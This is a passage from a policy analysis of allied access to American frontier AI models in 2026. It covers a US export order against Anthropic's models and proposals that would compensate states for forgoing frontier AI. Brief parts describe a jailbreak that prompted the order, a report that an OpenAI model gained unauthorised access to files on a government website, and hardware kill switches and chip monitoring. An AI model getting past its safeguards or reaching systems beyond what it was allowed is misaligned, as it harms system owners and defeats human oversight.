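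Recourse, meaning something to fall back on if protection fails, is the hardest condition to judge. Ukraine gave up its warheads without any, so an ally can show restraint even when it has no recourse. But this left Ukraine defenceless in the way critics of the decision had warned, and other governments have noticed. Japan's nuclear latency probably made it easier for Japan to accept dependence on the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives every member a smaller form of recourse by allowing withdrawal with three months' notice.

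If an ally has its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, a weapons programme is harder to detect and punish, because the ally needs fewer foreign suppliers and could finish a weapon before sanctions began to hurt. A guarantor therefore has reason to let an ally keep enough technology to feel safe, but not enough to complete a bomb before anyone could respond. Among the allies that still depend on the American nuclear umbrella, Japan is closest to that limit, and South Korea is now asking to move towards it.

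## Allied access to American frontier AI models in 2026

American allies now also depend on the United States for frontier AI, which most of them cannot easily replace. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI make the leading ones. These models can write software and find security flaws in it, so governments want them for defence as well as for their economies. Customers usually send requests over the internet to a model that the company controls, rather than holding a copy, so the company or a government with authority over it can cut them off at any moment.

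An access guarantee would be a promise that a state may use frontier AI models, or buy the chips that run them, without developing its own. In 2026, no ally had promised to forgo developing frontier AI in return for access. The year's events are therefore evidence about how reliable the United States is as a supplier, but not about whether it would keep such a bargain. They are still easier to interpret than the decades without a Soviet invasion, because a customer that loses access finds out the same day.

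### The order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under Project Glasswing, they used it to fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the users were in "more than 15 countries" and included power, water and communications organisations. By June Anthropic had two newer models. It restricted Mythos 5 to selected users and sold Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, to the public.

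On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

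Anthropic understood that the concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the information came from an Amazon researcher and reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic replied that the technique essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read particular code and fix its flaws, and that other available models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. This was Anthropic's account of its own product, but it also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

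Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A customer's address would not have been enough, since a French citizen working in Chicago counted as a foreign national. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

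Foreign customers had no warning, whereas even Taiwan got a year's notice before it lost its defence treaty.

The order also undercut the administration's own plan to sell AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump had created the American AI Exports Program to offer allies ready-to-use packages of American chips, models and software. After the order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the strategy behind the program was no longer relevant to the people making decisions, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

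### How access came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. These partners and their foreign employees could now use it without an export licence. The partners were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. For a few days, the more dangerous model was back in use while the one with stronger safeguards remained unavailable. This makes sense only because the government had approved each organisation that got Mythos 5.

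Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to DW, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | The public, worldwide | Selected organisations, some of them foreign |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
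| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American companies and agencies |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Selected organisations, with Anthropic and the government discussing more foreign ones |

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, restricted its newest models in the same month without receiving an export order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied by previewing it to a small group of partners and told the government who they were, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). An ally that wanted dependable access would therefore need protection against informal requests as well as legal orders.

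### Whether Washington can do it again

The Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", the term Lutnick's June letters used. Anthropic disclosed only that the government had cited "national security authorities", so the exact provision is uncertain.

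Reddie considers it unsettled whether export law covers a model that people use over the internet. Traditional export controls assume that something crosses a border, whereas the trained model stays on servers in the United States and foreign customers only use it remotely. A court might therefore have rejected the order, but Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the dispute ended without a ruling.

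Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which ended the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models". But the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it thinks fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the June order as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually affect other developers.

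A second order might also be easier to sustain. The first one cut off American customers too, which gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, told AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to establish their users' nationality. If companies can do that, the government could cut off only foreigners. Carrying out the threat would then do little harm to the United States, as with the threat over South Korea's reactor loan.

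Allies will have trouble predicting what might trigger another order. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, so allied governments would have to guess how it worked, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### What the allies asked for

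The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Evian in France a few days after the order. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries talked to Lutnick about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The Financial Times reported the plan first, and three diplomats then described it to Reuters. One of them said that the partners could be countries or companies. The difference would matter a good deal to an ally, because a licence for a German bank does not let the German government use the model. Eleven days later, Lutnick approved his list of trusted partners, which included no foreign organisations.

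The United Arab Emirates wanted a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process so that they could apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". West Germany had wanted much the same from NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, and it did get a permanent seat there.

The European Union came closer to getting Mythos. Anthropic offered it access in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost this chance when the order came days later. Lifting the controls put the EU back into negotiations but did not give it the model, although Chatham House presumed on 2 July that the EU would now regain it. On 1 July, a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said that the EU was looking forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic and in the meantime had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI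 model. Regnier added that European legislation was not up for negotiation in a planned technology dialogue with Washington, so the Commission may have feared that the Americans would ask for changes to its AI rules.

The dispute continued around NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Politico report on European allies who wanted the models for cyber defence and were frustrated by Washington's changes of policy. Only a few countries, including Britain, had initially been able to evaluate Mythos. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO had to adapt because AI was changing the threats it faced. The summit's official agenda barely touched on access, and the United States' treaty commitment to defend its NATO allies does not oblige it to share its software with them.

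### Britain's testing institute

Britain had better access than most allies but still lost some of it. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests new models for dangerous capabilities under voluntary arrangements with developers. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without first giving it to the institute for testing. This was the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

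Politico reported later that month that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

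The official's claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of Fable 5 in the spring and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more recently, both before release. The claim could still be true if American agencies had finished their own tests first each time. The British had not expected the change. The news broke while Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations in New York, proposing that the institute take a leading role in AI safety.

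The administration had reversed itself by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute could again test the most powerful models before release. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, another Bloomberg story, published by NDTV Profit, reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

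Lobbying worked for Britain, but its institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, and American developers benefit from its tests. Most allies have nothing comparable to offer. Britain also regained only the ability to examine new models, which does not entitle a British ministry or hospital to use them afterwards.

### The security reasons

The US government had good reasons to be careful about who used these models. According to Stanciuc, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. Any government would want to repair such flaws before foreigners had the same tool, and the official who spoke to Politico gave this as the reason for reviewing new models first. Allies could still depend on access despite a short delay for repairs if they knew about it in advance.

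Officials were also right to doubt the safeguards. Anthropic suspected that no company could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and thought that someone would probably find a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber capabilities. Allies that objected to losing access could still share Washington's worries about the technology. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

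Nationality was a crude way to separate safe users from dangerous ones. As written, the June order applied to the British testers who had examined Fable 5's safeguards but not to American criminals. Chatham House argues that such restrictions will not fully stop the technology from spreading, and that excluding allied safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation governments would need in a crisis.

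The allies had also done nothing to cause the order, which arose from a security dispute with Anthropic. The company was already in court with the Department of War over being labelled a "supply chain risk". Park Chung-hee could keep American support by stopping his weapons programme, but Germany and Japan could not have restored Fable 5 by changing their behaviour. An ally has less to gain from offering restraint in return for access if it can lose that access for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

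### What Pax Silica promises

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries as members after a summit in June, along with the European Union and Taiwan. The founding text, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, refers to Trump's call for alliances that "promote the adoption of trusted technology". That wording treats allies as future customers but contains no promise to keep supplying them.

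The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined Pax Silica on 23 June, according to XYZ's Polish report *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. The order against Anthropic was still in force, so Europeans joined an American AI partnership while Washington barred them from two of the leading American models. The National asked the State Department whether the restrictions contradicted Pax Silica. A representative replied that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". The representative gave a coherent account of American interests but did not address what the other members could expect.

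On 15 November the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. A News reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow the next week. The declaration (text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026) calls AI "super intelligence", the White House's preferred term, and has a footnote for participants who still call it artificial intelligence.

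The signatories declare a "common understanding" that sensitive technology and infrastructure need protection. The technology, which includes software and knowledge, would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage or economic leverage. The infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and communications networks. The signatories affirm that protecting both is a "shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, covering innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and security and resilience.

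The declaration mentions access only in its preamble, where the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". It does not oblige the United States to supply a model, to consult allies before withdrawing one, or to give them notice. Washington could cite the declaration to support another restriction, because the text reaffirms cooperation to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access". The declaration is a weaker promise than the Budapest Memorandum, which contained clauses that Ukraine could cite when Russia broke them. A signatory that lost access to American models would have no such clause to cite.

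Pax Silica may still give its members a place to argue their case. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) describes how the Netherlands joined while lobbying against the Match Act, a proposed American law that would restrict what the Dutch company ASML can sell and service in China. ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands has leverage that most members lack.

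### Building around the gaps

Jacob Helberg, the American official who created Pax Silica, criticises "digital sovereignty", the idea that countries should control the technology they depend on. According to XYZ, he thinks it can lead governments to inefficiently duplicate one another's investments. This comes close to asking allies not to build their own models, but he argued from efficiency and offered no guarantee of access in exchange.

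Allies had reason to ignore him after June. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit if they did, but Brookings, an American research institute without that commercial interest, also argued that the embargo labelled allies as adversaries and strengthened Europe's existing push for independent technology.

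Governments that kept working with Washington responded the same way. Narayan was due to argue in his October speech that Britain needed to develop more technology itself, even as he announced that the institute had its access back, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration and described its purpose as "Collaborative Sovereignty", which includes reducing dependence on external suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. Stanciuc writes that European allies were building their own defence AI while demanding access to America's.

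These efforts began before the June order. The French company Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Falcon models both date from 2023, and South Korea's government chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build a national model. But the order made the spending easier to defend. A domestic model gives a government a fallback, rather as Japan's plutonium does, and it can be useful for routine work without matching the best American systems. In cyber defence a weaker model is a worse substitute, because it may miss flaws that an attacker's model finds. In two pilot projects, the British government used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and it would want the best available model for the next search as well.

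Allies can also use open-weight models, which a government can download and run on its own computers. Kaplan (2025) announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that Meta was offering its Llama models for national security work to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the EU's institutions. Meta had already offered them to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. An ally can adapt Llama with its own secret data, and Washington cannot switch off a copy on the ally's servers. Chatham House notes that some countries prefer Chinese open models, which offer similar independence from Washington.

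A downloaded model stays available, but it does not improve unless someone retrains it, and its developer may not publish a successor. An ally with a copy of Llama would still have had to wait for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.1 with everyone else.

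## Proposals to compensate states that forgo frontier AI

No government is known to have offered its allies reliable access to frontier AI in return for restraint, but researchers have proposed several versions of such an exchange since 2024. Some proposals include guarantees of access. Others include guarantees of protection, which are promises to defend a state against harm done with frontier AI, or not to use such AI against it. Hardly any include an outright promise by the state never to build frontier models. Under most, the state would instead accept inspections, keep supplying chips or side with a superpower.

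### Chips for Peace

In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggested that the United States and its democratic allies do something similar with AI. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes and share its benefits, particularly with poorer members. They would also keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the most dangerous models away from non-member states.

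O'Keefe describes the shared benefits as compensation for the burden of the other commitments. A member might choose cheap access to frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. It could still host frontier developers if they met common safety standards, but it could no longer attract them with lax rules or sell chips to outsiders.

An international organisation would set the standards and inspect members. Members would also assess one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The most powerful members would contribute their own intelligence. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

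O'Keefe argues that if the shared benefits are computers or copies of models, a state can break the agreement and keep them, much as China kept what Soviet engineers had taught it. Online access avoids this problem because the supplier can end it at any time, but that also gives the recipient less reason to trust that it will last.

The plan would also be hard to enforce if the United States defaulted. O'Keefe wants procedures to check the impulses of powerful members, and these might have delayed the American export order of June 2026. But expulsion would hardly punish the United States, since its companies make most of the models the other members want, so the allies would have to withhold something it needs.

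### Chips in return for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that borrows from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets members export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards. A state could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if inspections by a new International AI Agency found that it complied with common safeguards. In exchange for access to the chips, the state would give up secret or unsupervised training of frontier models.

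Checks would begin with a registry of each chip's movements from factory to data centre. Belfield thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start one. Auditors would later look for diverted chips, and the chips themselves might eventually confirm their location. A state that failed its inspections could not buy more chips until it complied.

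Belfield expects this penalty to work because chips go out of date within years or even months, so a state cannot escape it by stockpiling them. The delay also helps the importer, which can keep running the chips it has while it negotiates, whereas it would lose access to an online model the same day. However, Belfield's list of possible chip features includes remote enforcement, which would remove this advantage.

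The terms of sale could also change with the government in Washington. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that divided chip buyers into three groups and left close allies almost unrestricted. By May, before the rule had come into force, the Trump administration intended to repeal it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Belfield concedes that his agreement would invite the same complaint about unequal rules as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in a public-private partnership. That would resemble the Multilateral Force, a jointly owned nuclear fleet proposed for NATO but never built, and would raise the same question of who decides how to use the shared assets.

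### What a supplier could share

O'Keefe and Belfield leave open how much compensation would be enough. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest that a leading state could share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. It could make any of these conditional on following safety rules. The paper is closer to a list of options than a draft agreement, so governments would have to negotiate the inspections and penalties.

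The form of compensation affects how well the recipient could protect itself if the supplier broke its promise. Computers and technical training would remain useful, but the recipient could also use them to build the models it had agreed to forgo. Shares in an AI company would also keep some value and would compensate for lost growth, but the recipient could not use the dividends to find flaws in a power company's software if nobody would sell it a model capable of finding them.

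Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing may be redundant because companies may sell to almost everyone. A guarantee would then matter only in the rare weeks when sales stopped, which is when a supplier would most want to break it. They also warn that powerful states could use sharing for coercion. An ally that relied on American models might find its access tied to an unrelated dispute, as happened with South Korea's military exercises in August 2026.

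Washington could also discourage other countries from building their own models without promising them anything. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) advised the US government to support access to useful AI applications abroad to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". This might work while the applications stayed available, but a country that lost access could not claim that the United States had broken a promise.

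### Allied chips for American models

In its newsletter, the research organisation Forethought advises middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea not to develop frontier AI, because they would find it very hard to catch up. It says they should instead bargain with the United States, which needs them in its competition with China. They would keep supplying chips and diplomatic support, and in return the United States would give their companies the same commercial terms as American ones and their armed forces comparable access.

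Each side could easily see whether the other was keeping to the deal. If Washington withdrew access, the allies would sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. The threat is also hard to believe from the allies that matter most. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and would be supplying the country that threatens to invade it, while Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China and North Korea.

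The exchange might also stop benefiting the United States if it developed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual work, because it might no longer need allied factories. Forethought therefore repeats a suggestion from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that allies should demand "kill switches" on American data centres, which would let them destroy the data centres if the United States withdrew access.

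This would be deterrence aimed at the guarantor, and it would lack credibility for the same reason as any nuclear threat over a minor dispute. Nobody would believe that Belgium would destroy American data centres because it had lost access to a model for three weeks. The threat might be believable if the United States cut its allies off permanently and began to threaten them. But the United States would first have to give those allies the means to destroy its most valuable infrastructure, and accept the risk that a hacker or a mistaken official would use them. If the United States became as powerful as the plan assumes, it might also find a way to disable the switches.

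Forethought proposes less drastic ways to give the United States a stake in the arrangement. Allies could host data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, invest in those companies, and use their models so widely that cutting allies off would cost the companies a lot of revenue. These measures would make the companies lobby for their foreign customers, but would not stop a president from cutting off access if the president decided that security mattered more.

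### Protection guarantees built into chips

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how states might promise not to use AI against one another. They describe a tamper-resistant processor, attached to each AI chip, that could prove what the chip had been doing or block prohibited operations. Nobody has yet built a version that rival governments would trust.

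They distinguish two kinds of promise. One is a sovereignty guarantee, under which a leading state keeps its lead but promises not to use it to threaten others. It might agree not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, which would also help countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. It might go further and agree not to deploy any powerful new offensive weapons. Other states would then have less reason to launch a pre-emptive attack on its AI programme.

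Under a balance-of-power guarantee, the leader would give up part of its lead. It could accept a limit on its computing power, share its best models or give other states a veto. In the simplest veto, each bloc's chips would need a licence that the other bloc could refuse to renew. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto regularly. Like the kill switch, it would give states that are behind some leverage to ask for a slowdown or a share of the technology, but using it would not destroy anything.

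Under their version of model sharing, the model would run on the recipient's own chips. Unlike with ordinary online access, the supplier could not withdraw the model or see how the recipient used it. The chips would also stop the recipient from copying the model or removing its safeguards. An ally with such a model could have kept using it through the order of June 2026, although it would still have depended on the supplier for newer models.

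Inspectors would have to watch the factories and test finished devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one device in a thousand would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. Checking how a state uses its AI is harder. It is barely possible to determine from a chip whether it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying packages or bombs. To confirm that nobody was inventing an unforeseen weapon, inspectors might eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system.

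If a state broke an agreement that relied only on verification, the others could stop complying too or retaliate in some other way. If the chips enforced the agreement's rules, no member could change the rules alone. A state that made its own chips could still leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones, but the others would have time to react.

Leading states would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, since it requires them to give up less. States that are behind have reason to ask instead for a balance of power while they can still bargain. If they accept a sovereignty guarantee and a new kind of weapon appears ten years later, they may be too weak to renegotiate.

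Forethought describes a more radical version of the sovereignty guarantee, in which developers would design superintelligence to refuse to help the United States crush middle powers. The United States could still become as rich as it liked. But the guarantee would bind only if the United States could not retrain the system, replace it or destroy it by force. Forethought acknowledges that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which might seem insane to Americans. During the Cold War, American presidents would not even give allies a vote on using nuclear weapons.

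### Relying on a superpower

Many middle powers may end up with no agreement. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower wins the race to superintelligence. The middle power gives up its independence, the superpower promises little or nothing in return, and nobody could check or enforce any promise it did make.

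For the wager to succeed, the superpower would have to develop advanced AI first, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war with its rivals, and then respect its ally's sovereignty. The ally could influence very few of these outcomes. Assuming, for illustration, that each had an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be only about 41 per cent.

Extended deterrence also relied on the guarantor having a serious rival, a condition the wager removes. The United States protected West Germany from the Soviet Union while remaining vulnerable to Soviet missiles, and it needed allies to compete. A state with overwhelming AI superiority might have no serious rival left. Its former allies would then no longer need protection from anyone else, but they might have to fear their guarantor.

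This reasoning depends on AI systems taking over AI research and continually widening the leader's advantage. If progress levels off first, siding with a superpower looks more like an ordinary alliance. Chatham House considers the United Arab Emirates a valued partner despite its dependence on American technology, because the country used its capital, energy and location to obtain advanced models and a place in the American data-centre network.

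Middle powers could instead try to stop the race to superintelligence. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that would impose export controls, then sanctions and finally economic isolation on any country doing dangerous AI research outside an inspection system. Its rules would take effect once members had at least 20 per cent of the world's output and population. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence. These threats would be strongest before a superpower believed it was close to winning, but the fewest governments would be frightened enough to make them then.

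### Binding the leading states too

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose compensating middle powers by making the United States and China forgo frontier AI too. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover models well short of today's frontier, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly four times the upper limit to train.

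Members could keep using existing AI, and access to AI infrastructure would be one incentive to join. States that did not join could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what now takes about nine times as much computing power. Inspectors would therefore interview researchers as well as visit data centres. A state that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if those failed, members could act to disrupt its programme.

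This agreement is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one important way, because the leading states accept the same limit as everyone else. But the United States and China would be the only initial members of the council that runs it, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. If they agreed to raise the limits, other member states could do little to stop them. Middle powers would rely on the two superpowers to restrain each other, as Poland did when Moscow negotiated over West Germany's access to nuclear weapons.

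The security benefit might be large if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe. The economic cost would also be large, and halting everyone's progress would not compensate anyone for it. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China is currently willing to sign such an agreement.

### How an agreement would end

Governments would also want to know when they could resume developing frontier AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits, including preparations against rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

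A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. He includes the clause mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed. None of the earlier treaties he surveyed, which include the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, defines when it has achieved its purpose and can lapse.

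The same right to withdraw would benefit the United States much more than a middle power. An American company could resume training with the engineers, chips and data centres it already had. A country that had given up its own programme would have four months to find replacements, and even the fastest plan for building one of the largest data centres takes a year. To compensate such a country, an agreement would need to extend the country's access beyond the agreement's end, at least until it could build an alternative.

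### A middle power's choice

A worked example can show when giving up a domestic model makes sense. Take a country with an economy of $2 trillion that could join other middle powers in building frontier models, or stay out in return for guaranteed access to American ones. The money figures are all assumptions:

- American frontier models add $40 billion a year to its economy.
- A model seven months behind them adds $30 billion.
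- Much older models add $10 billion.
- Its share of the joint project costs $25 billion a year.
- The project's models stay seven months behind the American ones.

The seven-month lag comes from Finke, who cites an estimate that American models are about that far ahead of Chinese ones. Assuming the same lag for a new project is generous, given how much China has spent. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, American models could handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the project's models could. When the American models could do tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, the project's models could do tasks that take about three.

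As long as Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, the project adds very little. If Washington cut the country off, the country could download a free Chinese model about as good as its own. It might not trust that model with sensitive work, but for most of the economy the $25 billion a year would be wasted.

If good models were no longer available to download, the country would lose $30 billion in a year without American access, or $10 billion if it had the project. The project would save $20 billion in that year but cost $25 billion every year, so on economic grounds it would not pay even if a cut-off were certain.

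Security could change the answer. Assume that with only old models to defend its networks, the country would suffer another $80 billion of damage from cyberattacks in a year without access, and that the project's models would prevent this. The project now saves $100 billion in such a year, and is worth its cost when

chance of losing access in a given year × $100 billion > $25 billion

The country should build if it puts that chance above 25 per cent. A guarantee that lowered its estimate from 30 per cent to 10 would change its decision, even though it would still expect to lose access about once a decade. An interruption of less than three weeks, like the one in June 2026, would cost less than $6 billion at the same rate. On these figures, such an interruption would not justify the project by itself, but it could raise the country's estimate of the chance of a longer one.

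### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison behind most of these proposals. One objection is that AI is useful for almost everything, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. A state that forgoes nuclear weapons can keep its reactors and loses little growth. The civilian and harmful uses of AI can't be separated as cleanly, because the same model that repairs a bank's software can also find ways to break into it.

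AI Frontiers also argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which a state needs for a weapon and suppliers can withhold. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers to China, and better methods reduce how many a developer needs. Belfield replies that chips are easier to control, because the sensitive goods on nuclear suppliers' export lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in chip production have between one and three. He is right about the present supply chain, but better methods let the same chip do three times as much each year, and plutonium has no comparable gain.

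The last objection is that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This weakens the case for treating a second-rate national model as a danger. It also means a country without the best model is less exposed than a country without a bomb whose neighbour has one. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might change this, but regards it as unproven. It favours governing AI through bodies that set shared standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for aircraft.

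Supporters of an exchange can answer that very few states could reach the frontier, so the rest would give up little by promising not to try. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) calls AI independence unattainable for middle powers and favours partnerships that combine their different strengths. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Middle powers that agreed not to train frontier models could still do this, provided they could use the models.

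But a state that gives up little cannot expect much in return. West Germany could have built a bomb fairly quickly, which gave Washington a reason to station troops there in return for its restraint. Most middle powers cannot plausibly threaten to build a frontier model. France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates may be exceptions, since Dennis and colleagues noted in January 2025 that companies there were trying to build one. The others get their bargaining power from things the United States needs, such as Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory chips or Gulf energy and capital. A deal based on these would be closer to a trade agreement than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

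A country that gave up frontier AI could still develop and use other AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. A smaller domestic model for tax offices and hospitals fits such a strategy while staying well below the frontier.

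### The five conditions applied to AI

The table judges each proposal by the five conditions drawn from the nuclear cases, as if governments had adopted it roughly as written.

| Proposal | Replaces what is forgone | Guarantor's stake | Detection | Punishment of the ally | Ally's recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Partly | Moderate | Partly | Yes | Little |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Partly | Moderate | Yes | Yes, with a delay | Chips already delivered |
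| Forethought's exchange | Largely | High, but could shrink | Yes | Yes | Withholding chips |
| Sovereignty guarantee | Security only | Low | Doubtful | Doubtful | Little |
| Balance-of-power guarantee | Largely | High | Partly | Yes | Veto or shared models |
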